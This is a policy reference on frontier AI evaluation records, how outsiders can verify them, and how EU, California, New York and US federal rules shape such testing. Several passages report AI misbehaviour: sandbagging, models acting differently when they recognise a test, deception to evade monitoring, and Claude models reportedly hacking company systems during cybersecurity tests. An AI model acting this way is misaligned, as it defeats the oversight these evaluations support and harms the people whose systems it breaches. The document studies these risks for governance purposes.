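# Standardised evaluation records for frontier AI models and their independent verification

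## What an evaluation record is and who can check it

An evaluation record is a structured account of one test of an AI model. It contains the question the test was meant to answer, the exact version of the model, the tasks, the settings, the results and the testers' conclusion. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, run such tests to find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and whether it deceives its users or goes beyond its instructions. The results inform decisions about release, and governments increasingly rely on them too. Most of the evidence stays inside the companies, so how far outsiders can trust a result depends on how much of it they can check.

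Take a sentence of the kind that a developer might publish with a new model: "The model did not reach our threshold for cyber attack." (It is an illustration and comes from no particular company.) An insurer or a ministry that wanted to rely on it would need to know a good deal more:

- Which version of the model did the testers use, and were its safeguards on or off?
- What is the threshold, and did the company fix it before it saw the results?
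- Which tasks stood in for "cyber attack"?
- How hard did the testers try to get a good performance, and with what tools, time and computing budget?
- Who or what graded the attempts, and how many attempts were there?
- Did anyone look for faults in the test itself?
- Who ran the test, and what did they stand to gain from the answer?

Most of this is generally agreed. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* similarly lists what an assessment needs to disclose, including the system tested, its tools, and the checks on the validity of the results.

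### The working parts of a claim

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. The cyber claim is about what the model can do. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, describes a common test format. The tester hides a "flag" in a target computer system, and the model passes if it finds the flag, so software can score the attempt without a human judge. The institute also found that performance varied greatly between areas of cyber work. A low score in one area is therefore weak evidence about the others, and a claim about "cyber attack" in general needs to be tested on tasks from several areas.

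A threshold is the level of ability or risk at which a rule or a company's policy requires a further step, such as stronger safeguards or a delayed release. A company may well write its threshold in words, but a test produces a number, so somebody has to decide what score counts as reaching the threshold, such as 15 tasks solved out of 40. UK AISI wanted to tie each threshold to a set of evaluations and define in advance which results would exceed it, but described this as a longer-term goal. If nobody has done this before the test, a finding that a model "did not reach" a threshold is partly a judgement made after the results are known.

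Elicitation is the effort that testers make to bring out a model's full ability. For a negative claim it matters more than almost anything else, because a model that fails for want of a decent prompt produces the same score as a model that cannot do the task. UK AISI listed five methods:

- rewording prompts;
- adjusting settings such as the randomness of the output;
- further training on similar tasks;
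- getting around the safeguards that make a model refuse;
- building software around the model that extends what it can do.

Even with all five, the institute thought it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to be near the most that a motivated attacker might achieve. Elicitation can also produce scores that are too high, if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks that they later score. The usual remedy is to keep separate sets of tasks for tuning and scoring. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the EU, has published guidance for outside evaluators. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asks evaluators who tune a test to document what they changed in each round, why, and how it affected the results.

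The harness is the software around the model during a test. It gives the model tools, manages its memory and collects its answers. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations often treated models like chatbots and just asked them questions. Testing whether a model can break into a computer requires a harness that lets it run a command, read the error message and try again. The same model can do well with one harness and badly with another, so a score reflects the model and harness together.

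A run log stores the inputs, outputs, tool calls and scores of each attempt. UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires contributors of new tests to supply a log as evidence that a frontier model or a human can complete at least one sample. Contributors must also read through logs by hand to look for connection errors and broken tools. Logs can show whether a score of zero came from a broken tool or an incapable model, which a table of results can't.

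The public normally sees a developer's evaluations of a model in a model report, usually titled "system card" or "model card". Details of how the developer reached its results can be scant, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

### First, second and third parties

Writers on testing classify checkers by their relation to the developer, but they disagree on the categories. The older scheme comes from conformity assessment, the field of showing that products and services meet stated requirements. In ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's international vocabulary standard, the first party provides the thing being assessed, a second party has a user's interest in it, and a third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

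The standard lists regulators that protect consumers as examples of second parties, because they represent users. A paid laboratory can still be a third party if it is outside the provider's control, but a consultant whom the provider controls is a first party.

Much of the writing on AI audits instead classifies auditors by whether they have a contract with the developer. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reserves "second party" for contractors of the developer, such as the big consulting firms, and "third party" for organisations with no contractual relationship to it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the same distinction but calls a hired auditor "external" and reserves "third-party" for auditors the company has not hired, such as regulators or journalists. Usage is looser elsewhere. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) counts another team in the same company as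 a second party, along with customers, and *Outsider Oversight* (2022) acknowledges that some people call a paid consultant a third party.

| Who checks | ISO/IEC | Contract-based usage, as in *Addressing the regulatory gap* | Usage from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency that tests or regulates | Second party if it represents users; third if it is independent and has no user's interest | Third party, if it has no contract with the developer | Third party |
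| Customer, including an agency that buys the model | Second party | Not a third party, because it has a contract | Second party |
| Evaluator whom the developer pays | First party if the developer controls it; otherwise it can be a third party | Second party | Second party |
| Evaluator with no payment from the developer and no plan to use the model | Third party, if independent | Third party, if it has no contract | Third party |

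The last column combines the two schemes. A second party has its own stake as a user, buyer or paid contractor, and a third party has none of these roles. A third party can sign an unpaid agreement on access to a model without becoming a second party; otherwise a public institute would stop being a third party if it signed a confidentiality clause. The same government can appear in two rows, as tester and as buyer. Because companies and journalists often call everyone outside the developer "third-party", this report uses "outside evaluator" as the general term.

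The labels are only a rough guide to independence. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators not be owned by frontier companies, have no other significant business with them, and receive no payment that depends on the findings. An evaluator paid a flat fee could meet all of these conditions and still be a second party.

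### Evaluation, verification and audit

Running the cyber tasks is evaluation. Verification is checking whether a specific claim is true, for instance that the model solved 6 tasks out of 40. An audit assesses a developer's systems and practices against a standard, with access to non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the words in much the same way, but applies "evaluation" to organisations as well as models. It argues for audits in addition to verification because a company that claims very little leaves a verifier little to check, and only an assessment against an outside standard can show what the company has not done.

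ISO/IEC distinguishes verification, which confirms that claims about past events or existing results are true, from validation, which confirms only that claims about an intended future use are plausible. For the cyber claim, a reviewer can verify that "the model solved 6 tasks out of 40", but this will not prove that "the model will give attackers no serious help", which is a forecast.

### Five kinds of check

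A sceptical outsider can do five things with the cyber claim, listed here from least to most demanding. The ordering is this reference's own, not an established scale.

The simplest check is whether the record is complete. A reader needs only the record to check whether it includes the model version, the tasks, the elicitation and the other required items. This check can find missing information, but it can't show whether the information provided is true.

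Re-scoring means grading the stored outputs again without running the model. The checker needs the run logs and the scoring rules. Re-scoring is almost trivial when the answer is a hidden flag, but many evaluations use open-ended answers graded by a second AI model, which can be wrong. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats scoring outputs as separate from generating them, and wants evaluators to compare automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample. Re-scoring can correct the grades but can't fix a weak attempt by the model, although someone who reads the logs may notice one.

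Re-running means repeating the same evaluation on the same model with the same settings. The checker needs access to the right version of the model, along with the tasks and the harness. Outputs vary from run to run, so the checker should not expect an exact match and needs enough attempts to tell chance from a real discrepancy. A successful re-run shows that the company reported its test fairly, but it repeats any defects in the test, such as tasks that were too narrow or poor prompts.

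A fresh independent test avoids those defects because the outside evaluator chooses the tasks and does the elicitation, but it requires much more from the developer. UK AISI wanted a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, the means to train it further, and regular technical discussions with the company's testers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, gives three reasons for outside assessment: confirming claims, adding independence of method and supplementing expertise. Re-scoring and re-running serve mainly the first, and the other two require a fresh test.

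Inspection of the company goes beyond the model to internal documents, computing records and staff. (ISO/IEC uses "inspection" more broadly, for examining any object against requirements.) Only inspection lets an outsider ask whether the company ran other cyber tests and left them out, or whether anyone consulted the results before the release. Brundage and colleagues say the hardest part is confirming that the company has disclosed every relevant system and training run, which they call the "completeness problem". They also grade audits by how much confidence each can support.

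A more demanding check does not replace a lighter one. Suppose the model solves 20 tasks in a new test, where the company reported 6. The model is evidently more capable than the company's result suggested, but the company may have honestly reported the result of its own weaker test. Re-running the company's test would show whether it did.

### From model cards to legal duties

Researchers, most of them at Google, proposed model cards in 2018 and 2019 as short documents to accompany a trained model and give the developer's own account of its intended uses and test results. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argued that independent auditors with secure access to private information should assess whether developers' claims were accurate. As models became parts of larger products, the term "system card" came into use alongside "model card"; OpenAI used it for its GPT-4 report in 2023.

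In July 2023 leading developers voluntarily promised the White House that they would have outsiders test their systems before release. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts that at the 2024 Seoul summit several companies pledged to support outside evaluations. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the standards institute NIST, and in November the American and British institutes released their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*.

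Public rules now cover part of this. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results are valid both within the test and outside it. Koivula and Tlaie read the code as requiring independent assessment in certain situations, whereas NPR describes outside evaluation under the Act as a recommendation. They may differ because signing the code is voluntary. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 relies on a classified threshold of cyber capability, and the Director of the National Security Agency determines which models exceed it. Companies also still make voluntary promises. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document containing a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator on their safety practices.

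## Which evaluation questions a government can put to developers

A government that relies on developers' evaluations has to decide what it wants to learn from them. "Is the model safe?" is too vague for any test to settle. "What did the model score on this benchmark?" has a clear answer, but the score may have little to do with the risk that worries the government. More useful questions are narrow enough for a test and still bear on a decision, such as whether to release the model. Six of them cover most of what current laws, codes and agreements try to find out, although no legal text contains all six in these words:

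- Capability: How well does this version of the model perform on stated tasks in a stated area, such as cyber attack, when skilled testers switch off its safeguards and try to get the best out of it?
- Uplift: How much better does a stated group of people do a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already have?
- Safeguards: How much time, skill and money does it take to get prohibited help from the model in the form in which customers will use it?
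- Conduct: In stated situations, how often does the model do things that its instructions do not allow?
- Validity: What evidence is there that leaked answers, cheating or the model's recognition of the test did not distort the results?
- Decision: What did the developer decide on the strength of the results, who decided, and which rule, fixed before the test, did they apply?

### What would count as an answer

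A developer answers the capability question with a score on named tasks and an account of the effort behind it. If the model refuses a task, the government learns little about its capability, because an attacker may find a way around the refusal. At a minimum, the developer has to state the model version, the tasks, the tools and prompts, the computing budget and the number of attempts. It should also state whether the score was still rising when the testers stopped. If the model in the earlier cyber example solves 6 of 40 tasks, and then 12 when the testers double its computing budget, it may solve still more with a larger one.

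How hard testers should try to elicit a model's capabilities depends on which attackers the government is concerned about. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires testers to be at least as good at elicitation as the people likely to misuse the model. It does not specify how good that is, but for protecting model files from theft, it describes one group of attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A government could describe the attacker in a capability test just as concretely, so that developers aim for the same standard.

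The uplift question requires a comparison between two groups. Suppose that 30 of 100 novices complete a laboratory planning task with the model, and 20 of 100 complete it with a search engine. The measured uplift is ten percentage points, but the margin of error for groups of this size is about twelve points either way, so the true uplift could be zero. A government needs to know at least the size of each group, who the participants were and which tools each group could use. A developer without such a trial can compare the model's score with an expert's, but this is weaker evidence because a novice may be unable to act on advice that an expert would find useful.

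If the baseline group is allowed to use last year's models, every new model looks like a small step, even when several small steps add up to a large one.

For safeguards, developers can easily report how often the model refuses a list of harmful requests. That figure covers only plain requests, and a determined attacker will try other methods. A better answer describes an attempt to break the safeguards, including who made it, how long they spent, what got through, and whether it still got through after an attempted fix. The testers need to face the same safeguards as customers will. If the developer intends to publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are needed to run the model), the testers also have to try removing the refusals through further training, because anyone with the weights could do the same.

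An answer about a model's conduct consists of a rate, the number of runs and a description of what the model was free to do. The description matters because testers cannot observe disobedience if the model has no opportunity to disobey. The number of runs matters because ruling out rare behaviour takes many of them. If a model breaks its instructions in 3% of runs, the chance of seeing no violation in 100 independent runs is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean result in 100 runs is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would mean 30,000 violations in a million similar tasks. Developers have seen such behaviour outside the laboratory. At the end of July 2026, Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, days after OpenAI had disclosed an attack by one of its agents, according to The Indian Express'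 *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

Governments can also ask how the developer checked that its other answers are valid. Leaked test answers and cheating usually raise a capability score. A model that recognises a test may lower its score by holding back, which researchers call sandbagging, or may behave better than it would in real use. A report of no problems is of little use unless the developer also states where it looked. At a minimum, the developer should search the training data for test material, read a sample of run logs, and report a second score that excludes suspicious attempts.

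To answer the decision question, the developer has to show the threshold as it stood before the test, the result and the choice it made, with dates, and name the person or committee responsible. If the threshold was 15 tasks out of 40, a score of 6 makes the decision easy, but with a score of 14 the developer should explain how it allowed for error. A good answer also includes what would reopen the decision, such as a new tool that makes the model more capable.

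### The EU Code and the AI Act

The EU comes closest to requiring all six answers. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), these developers have to evaluate the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

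The Act gives little detail about what a proper evaluation is, but the Code supplies that detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, though the duties in the Act also bind providers that have not signed. Arab 48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. The Code's safety chapter concerns only providers covered by Article 55 of the Act, a "small number" according to the European Commission. When the chapter was published, researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, described it as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

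The Code names four systemic risks that a developer has to assess for every model the chapter covers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes easier;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

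The developer must also look for other systemic risks, drawing on a longer list of examples. For each risk, it must run evaluations that are at least "state of the art", and some of the testing must be open-ended so that testers can find unexpected behaviour.

The Code requires capability testers to minimise both weak elicitation and deception by the model, and to give the model the kind of tools it will have in real use. Testers should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards where the risk calls for it. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

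The developer has to test its safeguards under attack, including attacks that train the model further, to the extent that its case for release depends on them. Its report then has to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, so readers can see how much of the claimed safety comes from the safeguards and how much from the model's lack of ability.

The Code covers the conduct question under loss of control and in a list of tendencies that developers have to consider as sources of risk, including disregard for the law, resistance to changes in goals, and collusion with other AI systems. For validity, the Code requires sound, reproducible results and gives examples of how to show this, such as keeping test data out of training, reading through the model's attempts, and documenting how the test differs from the real world.

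Of the six questions, uplift has the weakest basis in the Code. The Code's definitions of chemical, biological and cyber risk refer to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors, which is a comparison with what they could do without the model. But a trial with human participants is only one of the methods developers can use. They have to compare scores with human baselines "where applicable", and can do so without showing how well a novice performs with the model.

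The developer puts all of this in a model report and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Code requires the report to contain all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, with the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples let an official see what the test looked like but are far too few to estimate an error rate. The AI Office can request more.

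In the report, the developer must also answer the decision question by explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, what safety margin it used, under what conditions its argument would fail, and how it decided to go ahead, including any influence from outside evaluators. Under the Code, it may release the model only if the risks are acceptable, but it makes that judgement itself, and the report is due only when the model goes on the market. The AI Office may let a developer acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. In that case, the developer gives its reasons for release in an interim report and the test results later.

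One word in these rules has caused some difficulty. Outside evaluators should receive access that is suitable for their work, yet the Code defines "appropriate" only in general terms, as best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, tried to make this concrete with three levels:

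- Black-box access lets evaluators question the model and read its outputs, with minimal information about how it works.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and substantial information.
- White-box access includes the internals in full, the ability to train the model further, and comprehensive information.

Charnock and colleagues match the levels to the three parts of the Code's definition, in the same order, but this is their own interpretation and does not bind the Commission. They argue for deeper access mainly because it reduces false negatives, where evaluators miss a dangerous ability that the model has. For example, evaluators who can read the model's reasoning are better able to tell whether it refused a task or could not do it. Evaluators also have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and the evaluator Apollo had less than a week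 to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to make models they released before the duties began comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

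Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can request the documents developers must keep and any further information it needs to judge compliance, and the AI Office may first open an informal dialogue (Springlex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

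For such an evaluation, the European Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A 2026 Commission regulation sets out how these evaluations work. The consultation draft listed model weights and access to the computers that host the model among the possible forms of access, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. With such access, the Commission could test the model's capabilities directly instead of relying on the developer's answer.

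The first requests for information went out within the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set concerned safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. A second set, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data, though Arab 48 connects that figure with safety and security measures. A request is not a finding that a company broke the rules. Mondaq dates the requests to August 29, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed to Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the powers had been used for the first time, but did not name the recipients.

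According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German outlet Heise, the Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on what developers tell it, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. As far as these accounts show, it has not yet published an evaluation under Article 92, the strongest of its powers.

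### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, takes a lighter approach. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The main evaluation duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, test models against them, apply safeguards and use third parties. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

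The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property, and the model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
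- evade the control of its developer or user.

The California statute covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful oversight. It seems to exclude help for a human hacker who stays in charge, although such help is central to the EU's definition. A California developer could therefore address the statute's cyber risk by testing only what the model does alone.

The California text contains a baseline for uplift but no duty to measure against it. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". The baseline therefore includes search engines and textbooks but not other AI models. This avoids the problem of small steps, because a developer cannot excuse dangerous information by saying that a rival's model already provides it.

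SB 53 covers conduct in its definition of catastrophic risk and in two reporting requirements. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers must also report certain incidents within 15 days, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out does not count.

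The law barely addresses validity. It does not require a developer to describe its elicitation, search for leaked answers or publish run logs. The framework must describe how the developer reviews test results before deploying a model, but the required summaries do not have to include the developer's reasons for releasing a particular model. Developers may redact trade secrets and security information, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years. The main protection against a misleading summary is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

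New York's RAISE Act now follows California closely. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that earlier drafts required a third-party audit but the final act does not.

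The remaining differences are small but useful. The amended act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California requires only a description of the developer's approach. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework. A new office in the Department of Financial Services may consider further reporting requirements, so New York could add questions about validity or elicitation without a new law.

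DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes both states' laws as possible prime targets of a presidential order that directs federal agencies to contest burdensome state AI laws. The president has also proposed that federal law should override state rules on AI development.

### The agreements between CAISI and developers

The main federal channel for testing has been voluntary. On May 5, 2026, CAISI, the testing centre at NIST, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release, extending an arrangement that began with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

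These agreements differ from a reporting duty because government staff run the tests themselves. Developers often provide versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, so the centre can properly answer the capability question. Testing can take place in classified settings, which matters for weapons and cyber attacks because the most realistic tasks may be secret. Experts from other agencies may take part. The centre also has the logs of its own tests, so it can check for cheating without relying on anyone's summary.

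NIST announced no list of questions beyond "national security-related capabilities and risks", no threshold, and no duty on a developer to act on a result. It referred instead to "voluntary product improvements". A bad result could still influence a developer, but the public cannot find out whether it did.

### The texts compared

| | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | CAISI agreements, as announced |
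|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Yes, with elicitation that matches likely misusers | Summary of results; developer chooses the tests | As in California | Yes, for national security; CAISI runs tests itself |
| Uplift | Partly; a human trial is one option | Only a baseline, in the definition of catastrophic risk | As in California | Not specified |
| Safeguards | Yes, including under attack | Framework describes how the developer assesses them | As in California, but "in detail" | Not specified |
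| Conduct | Yes, under loss of control | Yes, for catastrophic harm; incident reports in 15 days | As in California; incident reports in 72 hours | Not specified |
| Validity | Yes | No | No, but the regulator may add reporting rules | CAISI can check its own tests |
| Decision | Yes, with reasons for each model | General process only | General process, "in detail" | Not specified |
| Who sets the threshold | Developer | Developer | Developer | No threshold announced |
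| Who receives the answer | AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary | The public gets summaries; the state also gets summaries on internal use | As in California | Government |

### Who should set the questions and thresholds

None of the three sets of rules in the table gives the government the job of setting the threshold. This choice was deliberate and is disputed.

The case for letting developers design their own risk practices rests on their expertise and the speed of change in AI. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed. They would let companies, which hold much of the technical knowledge, design these practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies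 verify the claims. SB 53 was only about a year old when they wrote, so their argument is more about the design of the policy than its results. Some of the report's contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the developers' reports, which doesn't make the argument wrong but does mean that not all of them are distant observers.

Critics can reply that a company that sets its own risk threshold may choose one that its model will not reach. The company can also change the threshold later, because both states let a developer revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If two companies define "high" cyber risk differently, a government cannot tell from their summaries which model is more dangerous. California's legislature said in its SB 53 findings that developers' reporting is not consistent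 enough and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law requires summaries of assessments that each company designs for itself.

Supporters of the California approach can fairly reply to part of this that the law binds a company to a threshold once it has published one. But this gives companies a reason to be vague, since a vague commitment is hard to break. Brundage and colleagues raised much the same problem about verification, which is that there is little to check when a company makes few claims. New York's demand for detail should help somewhat, if the state enforces it.

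Thresholds set by the government also have weaknesses. Officials may choose a bad one, and developers can train for a published test. Executive Order 14409 avoids the second problem with a classified threshold, but outsiders therefore cannot judge whether it is good.

Treating questions, tests and thresholds as separate choices resolves much of the disagreement. The argument about speed is strongest for tests, because a task that is hard this year may be easy next year. It is much weaker for questions, because "How much better do novices do with the model?" will still be worth asking when every current benchmark is obsolete. A government can therefore fix the questions and leave most of the tests to developers.

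Thresholds are harder to standardise. The Code names the four risks and requires measurable tiers for each, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached and a margin for error, but it lets the developer decide where the tiers lie. Requiring an unreached tier ensures that there is always a higher threshold, but it doesn't make different developers' thresholds comparable. The most practical remedy is probably to have every developer also report against a common reference, such as a shared set of tasks or a described attacker. The government would then not have to claim that it knows exactly where danger begins.

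### Harms that the six questions miss

Another objection is that these questions, whoever sets them, are about the wrong harms. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil society group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

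The legal texts give this concern some support. Under the California and New York definitions, a model that unfairly turned down 100,000 job applicants would pose no catastrophic risk, because nobody dies and no property is damaged. The Code is broader and requires developers to consider risks to non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health and freedom of expression when they look for systemic risks beyond the four it names. Developers must assess those four in every case, but they decide whether any of the others counts as systemic for their model.

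One reply is that discrimination in hiring depends heavily on how an employer uses a model, so evaluators should look for it in the finished hiring tool. Testing the general model before release may reveal little about it. The ability to help with a biological weapon, by contrast, lies in the model itself, and a government may not get another chance to act after release. The EU's frontier rules do not have to cover everything because it has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, which take effect in stages. The reply is less convincing in the United States, where SB 53 and RAISE contain no comparable rules for everyday uses.

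The objection also exposes a gap in the six questions. A model can discriminate even when it follows its instructions perfectly, its safeguards are intact and it has no unusual ability. None of the six questions, including the one on conduct, would reveal this. A government that cares about such harms has to add a seventh question, asking which groups of people are worse off when the model is used as intended, and by how much. Most of the evidence would have to come from real use, which developers and their customers can observe but an evaluator with a week of access before release cannot.

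## How the scope of a framework limits the evaluations built on it

A government sets the scope of a framework by deciding which risks, models and companies it covers, and at which stage of a model's life it applies. An evaluation record can be accurate and complete and still not help answer a question outside that scope. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, is a useful example because its scope is narrow and its text is short enough to examine clause by clause.

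### What Section 3 sets up

The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), runs to five pages, and much of it concerns the defence of computer systems. Section 3 deals with the testing of models. It gave a group of agencies, led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA, 60 days to set up the following procedure:

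1. The agencies develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
2. They set a threshold on that measure, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The Director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
4. A developer that chooses to take part can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
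5. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
6. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The section ends by stating that it authorises no mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

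The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that hands over its model five days before trusted partners get it still complies with the order. The period ends when those partners receive the model, which may be weeks before the public release.

The order is less clear about what the Director of the NSA decides. Section 3(a) refers to determining the threshold and then assigns "such a determination" to the Director, so read literally, it has the Director set the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as having the Director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The paper objects that no outside expert could then catch an error, and proposes federally funded research centres as assessors.

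The licensing clause limits only what agencies can do under the authority of Section 3 and doesn't affect their powers under other laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, mentions that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

### The unpublished framework

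The agencies met their August 1 deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the resulting framework as a set of voluntary assessments of how well a model can attack computer systems. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and the White House did not publish the framework itself, although it was unclassified. A spokesperson said that unclassified material does not automatically go to everyone, as TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* reports.

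The framework's text was still secret on September 10, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared, so outsiders could not tell what standards the companies had to meet. Neither the companies nor the government has to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place. OpenAI disclosed its participation voluntarily. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". From this the public knows that a review happened, but not the score or whether Astra was covered.

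In August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the framework had. On September 1 it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments, according to Allen (2026), writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* (Berg, 2026) reports that the case is in federal court in Washington, D.C.

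The government responded on October 30 by withholding all the records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports 30 records totalling 60 pages, including a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal and says it came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

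The government cited three exemptions in the Act to withhold the seven-page document. They cover classified national security information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged internal documents. The first exemption is hard to reconcile with the White House's position in August that the framework was not classified, though part of the document may be classified, or officials may have classified it later. The text was still not public in early November, so the following analysis of scope relies on the order itself.

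### Which risk

The order covers only cyber capability, so it excludes trials of biological uplift, tests of manipulation and most tests of loss of control.

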